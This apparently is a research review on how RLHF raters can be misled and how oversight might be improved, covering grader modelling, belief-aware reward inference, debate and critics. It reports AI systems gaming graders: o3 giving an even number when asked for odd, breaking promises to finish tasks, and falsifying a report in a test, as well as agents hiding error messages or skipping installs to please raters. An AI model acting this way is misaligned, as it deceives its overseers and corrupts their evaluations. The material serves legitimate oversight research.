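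### What o3 did when it learned what graders reward

In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking. To measure the tendency, they used their method of further training copies of a model on invented documents, which gives the copies opposite beliefs about what graders and others prefer. They applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

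The documents described harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They attributed opposite preferences to two of four parties: OpenAI's grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. There were six pairs of parties, three style choices and two ways to assign the preferences, which made 36 retrained copies of each version. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents and then took 14 coding tests.

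Early trials showed that the documents need two parties with conflicting preferences. When the documents gave only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

As the original training run progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

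In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finished tasks | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
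|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any of the documents. The striking change is therefore the fall to 9 percent once it learned that the grader rewards honesty, despite also learning that the leadership didn't. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

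Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but did poorly with a model trained to please users. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

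This is strong evidence that a network can contain a model of its grader that affects its answers, the second of the three meanings of "one level above". The evidence for growth during training comes from one run, though, and reading thousands of invented documents might have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also cite tests of Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which supports the same conclusion without relying on invented documents.

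### From games to raters

Pleasing a grader whose preference is known is much simpler than inferring how deeply a rater reasons. The documents stated the grader's preference, so o3 only had to act on it. A policy facing an unfamiliar rater would first have to work out her rule from her verdicts, and then work out why she follows it.

In the earlier quotation example, a level-1 rater trusts quotations and a level-3 rater checks every answer. Their verdicts would be:

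| Answer | Level-1 rater | Level-3 rater |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a quotation | Approves | Approves |
| Wrong, with a quotation | Approves | Rejects |
| Right, without a quotation | Rejects | Approves |
| Wrong, without a quotation | Rejects | Rejects |

One approval of an answer with a quotation is little evidence of whether the rater trusts quotations or checks answers. If 80 percent of such answers are right, a rater who checks would approve ten in a row only about 11 percent of the time, and thirty in a row about 0.1 percent of the time. A policy that saw thirty of one rater's verdicts could therefore distinguish the two kinds of rater quite reliably.

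The policy still couldn't tell the rater's level. The level-4 policy in that example goes back to writing like the sincere level-0 writer. The best response is to trust quotations again, so the level-5 rater behaves exactly like the level-1 rater, as in the coin game's loop. A policy that seeks approval only needs to know the rater's rule, not her level, because the same answers get approval from both raters.

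Finding that rule would be harder than finding an opponent's next move in these games. Zhang and Sarkar's models were given the rules and the payoffs, and they only had to answer with a single number. A policy isn't told how much a rater cares about being right, how much time she has or what she knows about the subject, and it has to write a whole answer that suits her. In ordinary RLHF it isn't given her past verdicts either, only scores from a reward model that combines the judgements of many raters. A chatbot in a long conversation with one user is closer to the games, because the conversation includes the user's reaction to each earlier answer.

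Results from the games could also understate the danger that models pose to raters. An opponent in a game punishes a wrong guess about its next move, while a busy rater may approve any answer that looks well supported. A policy in training can also exploit a rater's habits without inferring them, as when the policy in Wen and colleagues' study wrote incorrect programs that passed raters' own tests.

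## The view that modelling raters' reasoning can correct their ratings

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp and the raters approved, so training rewarded the wrong movement. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating an approval as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approves because she thinks she saw a grasp, her approval is evidence that she values grasping, but it doesn't show how much she values a hand in front of a ball.

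The strongest argument for modelling raters is that a developer who knows how a systematic mistake arises may be able to undo it. In one account, based on level-k theory, a level-1 rater makes the mistake because they believe the writer is sincere.

### Separating what a rater wants from what she believes

In the earlier quotation example, 60 percent of the answers are right. A level-1 rater believes an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right if it has a quotation and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't.

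Suppose she gives each answer a score that reflects those beliefs. If she cares only about correctness, she scores answers with a quotation 0.8 and the rest 0.3. An ordinary reward model would learn that a quotation is worth half a point. A developer who knows her beliefs can instead write v₁ for the value she puts on a right answer and v₂ for the value she puts on a quotation in itself, and solve

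0.8 = 0.8v₁ + v₂

0.3 = 0.3v₁

The solution is v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, so she wants right answers and doesn't care about quotations. A wrong answer with a quotation should get 0, even though she gave it 0.8.

This works only because she rated both kinds of answer. Once the policy adds a quotation to every answer, the developer no longer has the second equation. The first equation fits a rater who wants right answers and one who only likes quotations (v₁ = 0, v₂ = 0.8) equally well. The developer therefore needs ratings from before the policy began exploiting the cue, or ratings of answers whose cues the developer has changed.

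A more serious limit is that the calculation recovers what the rater wants but doesn't show which answers meet that standard. Somebody still has to know that the wrong answer is wrong before giving it a 0. That is easy for the robot hand, because the simulator records where the hand is. For a question about a long article, the developer would need a checker more reliable than the rater, and could then use that checker to reward correctness directly. There was already little doubt that raters want correct answers. The correction should help most when the facts are on record but people's priorities are unclear.

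### Measuring who trusts a cue

To find out what raters believe, a developer can plant cues independently of correctness. The developer takes questions with known answers, prepares right and wrong answers to them, and tosses a coin to decide whether each one gets a quotation. Suppose that a share w₁ of the raters are at level 1 and approve whatever has a quotation, while a share w₃ are at level 3 and check every answer. If every rater slips and gives the opposite verdict with probability ε, then

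P(approve) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(w₁Q + w₃C)

where Q is 1 if the answer has a quotation and C is 1 if it is right, and both are otherwise 0. With 70 percent of raters at level 1, 30 percent at level 3 and a slip rate of 5 percent, the approval rates would be:

| | With a quotation | Without a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 32% |
| Wrong | 68% | 5% |

The developer sees only the table and infers the raters' behaviour from it. The approval rate for wrong answers without a quotation gives the slip rate, 5 percent. Adding a quotation to a wrong answer raises approval by 63 percentage points, and dividing that by 0.9 gives an estimate that 70 percent of raters trust quotations. With 100 verdicts in each cell, this estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points.

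The coin toss is needed because quotations and correctness normally go together. On the sincere writer's answers, a rater who trusts quotations and one who checks everything would give the same verdict 76 times out of 100. Several verdicts from each rater are also needed, because the same table could come from raters who all trust quotations 70 percent of the time. If each rater judges ten wrong answers with quotations, a mix of raters who trust quotations and raters who check everything will split into people who approve nearly all of them and people who approve almost none, whereas most raters who trust quotations 70 percent of the time will approve about seven.

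*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some theoretical support for planting cues. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at different rates, and an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time and the user mistakes 40 percent of its failures for successes. The option seems to her to succeed 70 percent of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often, and the observer can't tell the two users apart however long they watch.

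An observer who intervenes can do better, for example by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons that option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because she discounts failures that contradict what she already believes. The test can still miss a fixed bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, for instance, reacts to forced failures as an unbiased user does. A developer who plants cues is in a better position than this observer because the developer knows which answers are right.

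Even a good estimate of the raters' rule may not reveal their level, because an ordinary bias can look like scepticism. Cheng and colleagues simulated people's beliefs with several equations, including one by the economist David Grether that raises the weight of the evidence to a power. With a power of 0.5, a level-1 rater underreacts to a quotation and is 71 percent confident in the answer, rather than 80 percent as under Bayes' rule. A rater who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but suspects that a third of the answers come from a policy that always quotes, is also 71 percent confident. The two raters differ on answers without a quotation, which the underreacting rater gives a 44 percent chance of being right and the suspicious one gives 30 percent. A developer who fitted levels without allowing for underreaction, and asked only about answers with quotations, would overestimate how strategically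 the raters think.

### What a sceptical reading gains

Now suppose every answer comes from the optimised policy, which always adds a quotation. If we read the quotation as a level-3 rater would, our confidence in each answer falls from 80 to 60 percent. That improves calibration, but accuracy stays at 60 percent because the quotation no longer carries information, and reinterpreting the ratings cannot restore it.

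A mixed population leaves some information to use. If half of 200 answers come from the sincere writer and half from the optimised policy, they divide as follows:

| | With a quotation | Without a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 108 | 12 |
| Wrong | 52 | 28 |

An answer with a quotation is now right 67.5 percent of the time. Approving those answers and rejecting the rest gives 136 correct verdicts, or 68 percent. A level-1 rater who still believed the old figure of 80 percent would give the same verdicts, so knowing the true mixture makes her less overconfident but no more accurate.

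The lower confidence is useful if it changes what she does next. In the earlier example, where a correct verdict was worth 1 and a check cost 0.35, checking an answer with a quotation is worthwhile once confidence falls below 65 percent. At 67.5 percent a check is not yet worthwhile, but confidence drops to 65 percent when about 64 percent of the answers come from the optimised policy. An estimate of that share could therefore help a developer decide when to spend money on checks.

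Correcting the rater's beliefs doesn't remove the policy's incentive to add quotations either. In the mixed population, a perfectly calibrated rater would score an answer 0.675 with a quotation and 0.3 without one, so a policy trained on her scores would still learn to include a quotation in every answer.

### Retraining and the return of the cue

The developer could stop rewarding the quotation altogether, for example by changing the reward model without involving the raters. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes pairs of answers that people have compared, adds a suspected superficial cue to the rejected answer, leaves the preferred one unchanged, and retrains the reward model on the new pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that editing five reward models to reduce their biases raised their average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. These are large gains for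 methods that need no theory of how raters think. But the pairs in *RewardExplainer* keep the original human preference. If a rater preferred a wrong answer because of its quotation, adding a quotation to the other answer doesn't correct her choice, and the reward model has to learn some other reason to prefer the wrong one.

Suppose the correction works and the policy gets no reward for quotations. The penalty on distance from the starting model then pulls the policy back to quoting as that model did, which makes quotations informative again. Raters who notice this will go back to trusting quotations, and a new reward model trained on their ratings will reward quoting.

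| Round | Does a quotation earn reward? | Policy after training | Share of quoted answers that are right | Best accuracy using only the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Always quotes | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | No | Quotes as it did at the start | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | Yes | Always quotes | 60% | 60% |

This is the same loop that the levels form, except that it happens over time. In that loop, a level-4 policy writes like a sincere writer and a level-5 rater trusts it. An estimate of the raters' levels would be out of date after each round, because it describes how they judged the previous policy.

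The cycle follows from the numbers in the example and depends on how the developer retrains. If round 2 starts from the round-1 policy and the penalty measures distance from that policy, retraining doesn't remove the quotations, and they stay uninformative. If retraining does restore the sincere habits, the developer can break the cycle by continuing to give quotations no reward, even after they have become a good sign of correctness. This makes the training signal up to 16 points less accurate in round 2, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping quotations informative.

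### What a belief model leaves undetermined

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea of correcting for raters' beliefs a more general mathematical form. It considers a rater who sees only part of what an AI system does. She assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced what she saw, and her rating is the average value of those sequences, weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary RLHF treats this rating as the value of what happened, so with unlimited data it selects the policy that looks best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is worse than the truly best one, it must make her overestimate its results more than the best policy would, give up some real value to make her underestimate them less, or do both.

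In one example, an agent has to install the NumPy software package, and the rater sees only a log. The log shows no message whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or skips the installation. When the simulated rater believed with 90 percent probability that no message meant success, an agent trained with ordinary RLHF learned to skip the installation. When she believed this with only 10 percent probability, the agent learned to print a long log that she would have preferred not to see. An agent whose training took her beliefs into account learned to install NumPy without the long log in both cases.

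The results were less clear for a second package, CUDA, where the agent could suppress error messages. Belief-aware training produced the best policy in one case, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck, but in the other the agent still hid the errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so only the average value of those two outcomes can be inferred from the ratings. A reward function that gives suppression an extremely high value can therefore fit the ratings perfectly. These experiments are a proof of concept at best, because the training method was given the simulated rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities.

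People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré replace the sequences with features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". Two formulas connect the features to the rater's feedback:

G(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ

F(o) = Σ bᵢ(o)vᵢ

x is what the AI system did and o is what the rater saw. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i was really present, bᵢ(o) is how strongly she believes it was present, and vᵢ is how much she values it. G is the true return and F is her feedback. The developer knows F, fᵢ and bᵢ, finds values vᵢ that fit F, and uses them to calculate G. The two equations for the quotation example are a simple case of the second formula.

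Different values v and v′ fit the feedback equally well if

Σ bᵢ(o)(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) = 0

for every observation o that she rated. If they also give different true returns, the feedback can't determine which return is correct. Lang and Forré call the set of such differences the ambiguity, and a belief model is complete when there is none. One sufficient condition is that the real features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of feature combinations that the rater believed she saw.

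Suppose the robot hand's rater has only approved a video in which she mistakenly saw a grasp. The developer learns that she values grasping, but not how she values a hand that is merely in front of the ball. If she also sees the hand from the side, recognises that it isn't touching the ball and gives it a zero, the developer learns that value too, and her first approval is no longer a problem.

Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and the rater judges four programs. One contains a vulnerability that she misses. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings contain no information about how bad one would be, and a reward inferred from them could favour vulnerable code. Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that she does notice makes the model complete,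 although she still misses the first.

This result is encouraging for the view because raters don't have to be right every time. They have to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, and the developer has to know when they noticed it, which is harder. Somebody also has to supply the real features fᵢ, which for code means finding the vulnerabilities that the rater missed.

### Belief models that are only roughly right

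No developer will know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. The size of that error depends on how clearly the feedback separates different returns. If two returns would produce almost the same ratings, a slight error about the rater's beliefs can cause a large error in the inferred return. A badly wrong rater model can give worse results than not modelling the rater's beliefs at all.

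Lang and Forré propose another approach, called covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the other can. A covering model can use quite different features from the rater's. If it is also complete, it leads to the correct return. But a more flexible model fits more explanations of the same feedback, so a covering model's ambiguity is at least as large as that of the model it covers.

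One example is a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model that gives every position its own value covers her beliefs, but it is ambiguous, because a reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image cancel out in her feedback. Assuming that mirrored positions have equal value removes the ambiguity. A covering model therefore needs enough flexibility to include the rater's beliefs and enough prior knowledge to rule out the alternatives.

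Their practical proposal uses the internal activity of a large AI model as the features. One copy reads everything that happened and supplies fᵢ. A second copy has to represent what the rater believes, and supplies bᵢ. The developer trains a simple linear reward on the second copy to predict the ratings, then attaches that reward to the first copy to score the policy. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get the second copy:

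- give the same model only what the rater saw
- tell it to think like a typical human evaluator
- use an earlier, less capable version from the same training run

The first option seems the most workable, because it needs no theory of the rater's mind. It suits cases where the rater isn't shown some information and a more capable reader couldn't recover it. It would work less well for Wen and colleagues' reading task, where raters had three minutes with the whole passage, since nobody knows which parts they read. The other two options rely on the AI model sharing people's blind spots. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal features, and an early version of a model could easily make mistakes that no person would. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they didn't test it.

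### Raters who don't look closely

A rater can approve a wrong answer without holding any particular belief about quotations, simply because she didn't look closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two answers as

log-odds of choosing A = d + aΔ

where Δ is how much better A is on careful reflection, a is how much attention the rater pays to that difference, and d is a pull towards one answer that doesn't depend on Δ, such as its position or format. An even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good. It can also mean that one is much worse and raters rarely notice why. Ordinary reward models treat both cases as a small difference in quality.

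Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time each, but C's flaws are obvious next to B, so they prefer B to C 88 percent of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent. The usual reward model ranks B above A, and more ratings in the same proportions won't change that.

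Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate quality, attention and the pull d. For any set of qualities, some choice of d explains the data perfectly. Even when attention is known and d is zero, low attention increases the number of ratings needed. If 55 percent of choices favour the better answer, identifying it with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 82 ratings. Halving attention raises the minimum to 325.

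Votes from Chatbot Arena contain more circular preferences than chance would explain (4.2 percent of the variation, against an expected 2.5), so no single set of scores fits them exactly. Uneven attention could produce this pattern, but the misfit is tiny, and combining different voters and prompts could also have caused it.

Response times might help to distinguish close answers from hidden differences. When 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average if the bars were equally close to it and 1.4 seconds if the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but the response time revealed a little. This may not hold for misleading answers, because a rater who trusts quotations could approve a wrong answer that contains them as quickly as an obviously good one. Planted cues would still be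 needed to distinguish them.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried a simpler correction. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets the precision of that choice to

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the point at which distrust begins and k is how sharply it sets in. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with D at 0.8 gets a precision of 0.05 and one with D at 0.2 gets 0.95. By default, their data contained three biased choices for every sound one. At the start of training, three biased choices would then pull the reward model with a combined weight of 0.15, against 0.95 for the sound one.

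Models trained this way preferred biased answers less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the biased choices were simulated, in questions designed to trigger well-known fallacies, and the judge had to recognise the biased answer. A judge that can do this reliably could label the answers without the human ratings. Horter and colleagues report that a rough judge is good enough, after a correction based on 20 labelled examples for each type of bias. This makes the method a plausible way to correct ratings distorted by familiar fallacies, but it offers less protection against a policy that finds a new way to convince both the raters and the judge.

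### Where depth of reasoning could enter

None of these methods models how many steps a rater reasons. Lang and colleagues and Lang and Forré model beliefs about what an AI system did, Xing models attention, and Horter and colleagues model the chance that a choice is biased. The earlier methods that *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists also concern beliefs, such as mistaken ideas of how an environment works. The case for modelling raters is therefore much stronger than the case for modelling how many steps they reason.

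Levels fit naturally into the work by Lang and colleagues, because a rater's beliefs about what happened can come from her beliefs about which policy produced it. A level-1 rater would assign all probability to the sincere writer, a level-3 rater would assign it all to the optimised policy, and a rater in a cognitive hierarchy would divide it between the two. Levels would give the developer a short list of plausible belief models to test with planted cues, which is much easier than estimating a rater's beliefs from scratch.

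Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal rater who knows the exact policy and how its environment works. Her ratings are correct on average, even if she sees none of the policy's behaviour. In the quotation example, she would score every answer from the optimised policy 0.6, because 60 percent of them are right. She could therefore compare two policies fairly, though she couldn't tell which answers were wrong. She would also need to know each new version of the policy as training changed it, and a reward model fitted to her earlier ratings would not account for those changes.

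## The view that rater models are too fragile and the evaluation should change

A developer who uses a model of the rater to interpret ratings has to decide how many steps of reasoning the model should assume. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that assuming people are too strategic is worse than assuming they are not strategic enough, at least when the person and the AI want the same outcome. A developer could respond by choosing the simpler rater model or, more radically, by making answers easier to check, so that it matters less how the rater reasons.

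### Literal and pedagogic people

Milli and Dragan consider a robot that learns what a person wants by watching what she does. There are four players:

- The literal human, H₀, simply pursues her goal.
- The literal robot, R₀, infers her goal on the assumption that she is literal.
- The pedagogic human, H₁, chooses actions that will teach the literal robot her goal.
- The pedagogic robot, R₁, infers her goal on the assumption that she is teaching.

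In the numbering for writers and raters, these are levels 0 to 3.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a one-half chance that walking on the grass is allowed, and then sees a person take the pavement. A literal human would take the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed and always if it weren't, so the literal robot puts the chance that the grass is off limits at two thirds. A pedagogic human would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so the pedagogic robot is certain that it isn't. If the person wasn't trying to teach anything, the pedagogic robot is wrong to be certain.

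Write U(H, R) for the payoff that the human and the robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because teaching is meant to help that robot.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

If the human's teaching is no worse than her ordinary behaviour, a literal robot that watches a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot that watches someone who isn't teaching. This holds even if the human isn't fully rational.

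Milli and Dragan tested this ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their route, so they had a reason to teach. This second group was more likely than the first to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

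Each robot then guessed the reward function from the person's route. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from the model.

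One difference is that some people in the teaching group apparently didn't teach, since the literal model fitted 30 percent of them better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90 percent the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. This is a worry for anyone who models raters, because people departed from the model even though researchers had already tuned it to the data, in a toy world with only eight possible goals.

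### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help the pedagogic robot guess their goals. The model was an even mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour, and it predicted the teachers' moves much better than either the literal or the pedagogic model alone. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how this can happen. Nine people have either goal A or goal B, and each chooses one of three actions. Two models are both right about people with goal A but disagree about people with goal B.

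| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the 3 people with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Choices of the 6 people with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1's prediction for goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's prediction for goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed choices exactly and makes them four times as likely as model 2 does. Now suppose someone uses the models to infer goals from actions, and assumes that the two goals are equally common. Only action 2 is ambiguous. Model 1 implies that a person who chose it is equally likely to have either goal, while model 2 gives goal B a probability of two thirds, which is correct for this sample. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 1/8 with model 1 and 4/27 with model 2. (The paper misprints the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the result.)

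Model 2 does better because its error offsets a wrong assumption about how common the goals are. Goal B is actually twice as common as goal A. With the right proportions, model 1 would infer goals better. Similarly, a developer's rater model could predict approvals very well but misjudge what raters want because another assumption is wrong, such as how often the answers are right.

### When the two sides want different things

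The proof assumes shared payoffs, which a developer and the raters roughly have. Some raters may mark a small mistake harshly to teach the policy to avoid it. According to the ranking, a developer who wrongly assumes raters are teaching in this way can't do better than one who takes ratings at face value when raters are teaching. A developer who takes ratings at face value in this sense can still model raters' beliefs, since a rater who isn't trying to teach can be wrong about what she saw.

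A policy trained for approval doesn't share the rater's payoff, because it also gains from undeserved approvals. The second line of the proof therefore fails, as the quotation example shows. The table gives the rater's accuracy when she checks nothing.

| | Sincere writer (level 0) | Policy that always quotes (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater trusts quotations (level 1) | 76% | 60% |
| Rater gives quotations no weight (level 3) | 60% | 60% |

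If the writer shared the trusting rater's payoff, adapting to her would keep her accuracy at 76 percent or raise it. Here it falls to 60 percent, so the proof does not guarantee that reading the policy's answers literally is safer.

The third line measures how much accuracy a rater loses by assuming too high a level, regardless of what the writer wants. A level-3 reading of a level-0 writer cuts accuracy from 76 to 60 percent, because the rater ignores a useful cue. Her suspicion helps only if she goes on to check the answers.

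Suppose again that a correct verdict scores 1 and a check subtracts 0.35. A level-3 rater who checks everything scores 0.65 per answer, whoever wrote it. A level-1 rater who trusts quotations scores 0.76 with the sincere writer and 0.60 with the optimised policy. Unjustified suspicion therefore lowers the score by 0.11 per answer, and unjustified trust lowers it by 0.05. In this example, too, assuming too much strategy is worse than assuming too little, but other numbers could easily reverse that.

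If checking an answer lowers a rater's payoff by less than 0.2, even a level-1 rater would check every answer, because she expects each check to gain her at least 0.2. She would then behave exactly as a level-3 rater does, so the developer doesn't need to know which she is. This seems to me the best argument for changing the evaluation.

An imperfect check can still raise accuracy. If it catches 70 percent of the 40 wrong answers in every 100 and never rejects a right one, 12 wrong verdicts remain and accuracy rises to 88 percent. This holds for both writers, because the check doesn't depend on quotations. If the policy learned to get wrong answers past the check, so that it caught 30 percent of them instead, accuracy would fall to 72 percent.

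### Giving raters sources and time

The simplest way to make checking easier for raters is to find the evidence for them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters and an AI model that could search the web each judged whether the sentences were accurate.

Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, majority votes among them 80.6 percent, and the AI model 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI model's repeated attempts agreed least, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, against 71.3 percent for the raters' majority vote. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI model raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When the raters also saw search results and selected evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

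Raters relied too much on the AI model when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation of the answer might always defer to the AI assistant. By contrast, search results and evidence alone helped when the model was right without hurting when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, help became less useful, until even the evidence alone stopped helping and the kinds of help that pushed raters towards a verdict became harmful.

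More time and open access to the web aren't enough if the rater has already seen a plausible answer. In the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. About half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

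The list made no difference. People were right 73 percent of the time with it and 74 percent without it, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. Worse, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, including in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. The list itself may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its suggestions would help.

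Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to show that raters should research a question before seeing the answer, but this would be easy to try.

### Critics and debate

An AI critic reads an answer and points out its flaws. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Both methods depend on it being easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. If so, the rater only has to check the disputed step.

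The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a very simple version. They had 192 people answer four questions each with help from a chatbot, and half first read arguments for both options. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those who read them did better on the questions that the model had got wrong, which matter most for the false positive rate.

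*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 human judges. The questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. In another condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

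| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy started below 50 percent in the debate condition partly because about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these errors, and the gain was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6 percent isn't far above guessing. The debate and adviser groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Discussion among the judges after the debate didn't improve their accuracy, and voting worked better.

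An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 found a similar pattern. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent.

These comparisons may make debate look better than it is, because an adviser who has to defend a false statement half the time is worse than the advisers people use. Recchia and colleagues knew of no test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that argued for the answer it believed. Neither of the two debate experiments clearly showed judges doing better with debate than with that kind of adviser.

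AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Yet in the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. Developers who want an AI judge to score debates during training would need to test that particular judge.

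*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged. In three pairs, adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of correct answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

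The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the two failed pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. With only five pairs, this is a promising hypothesis at most, but it fits the human experiments well. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues also did worse when given a verdict than when given evidence. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

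Elasky and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invented flaws. Jain and colleagues add that people working with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code, did not outperform CriticGPT on its own.

### Answers that are easier to check

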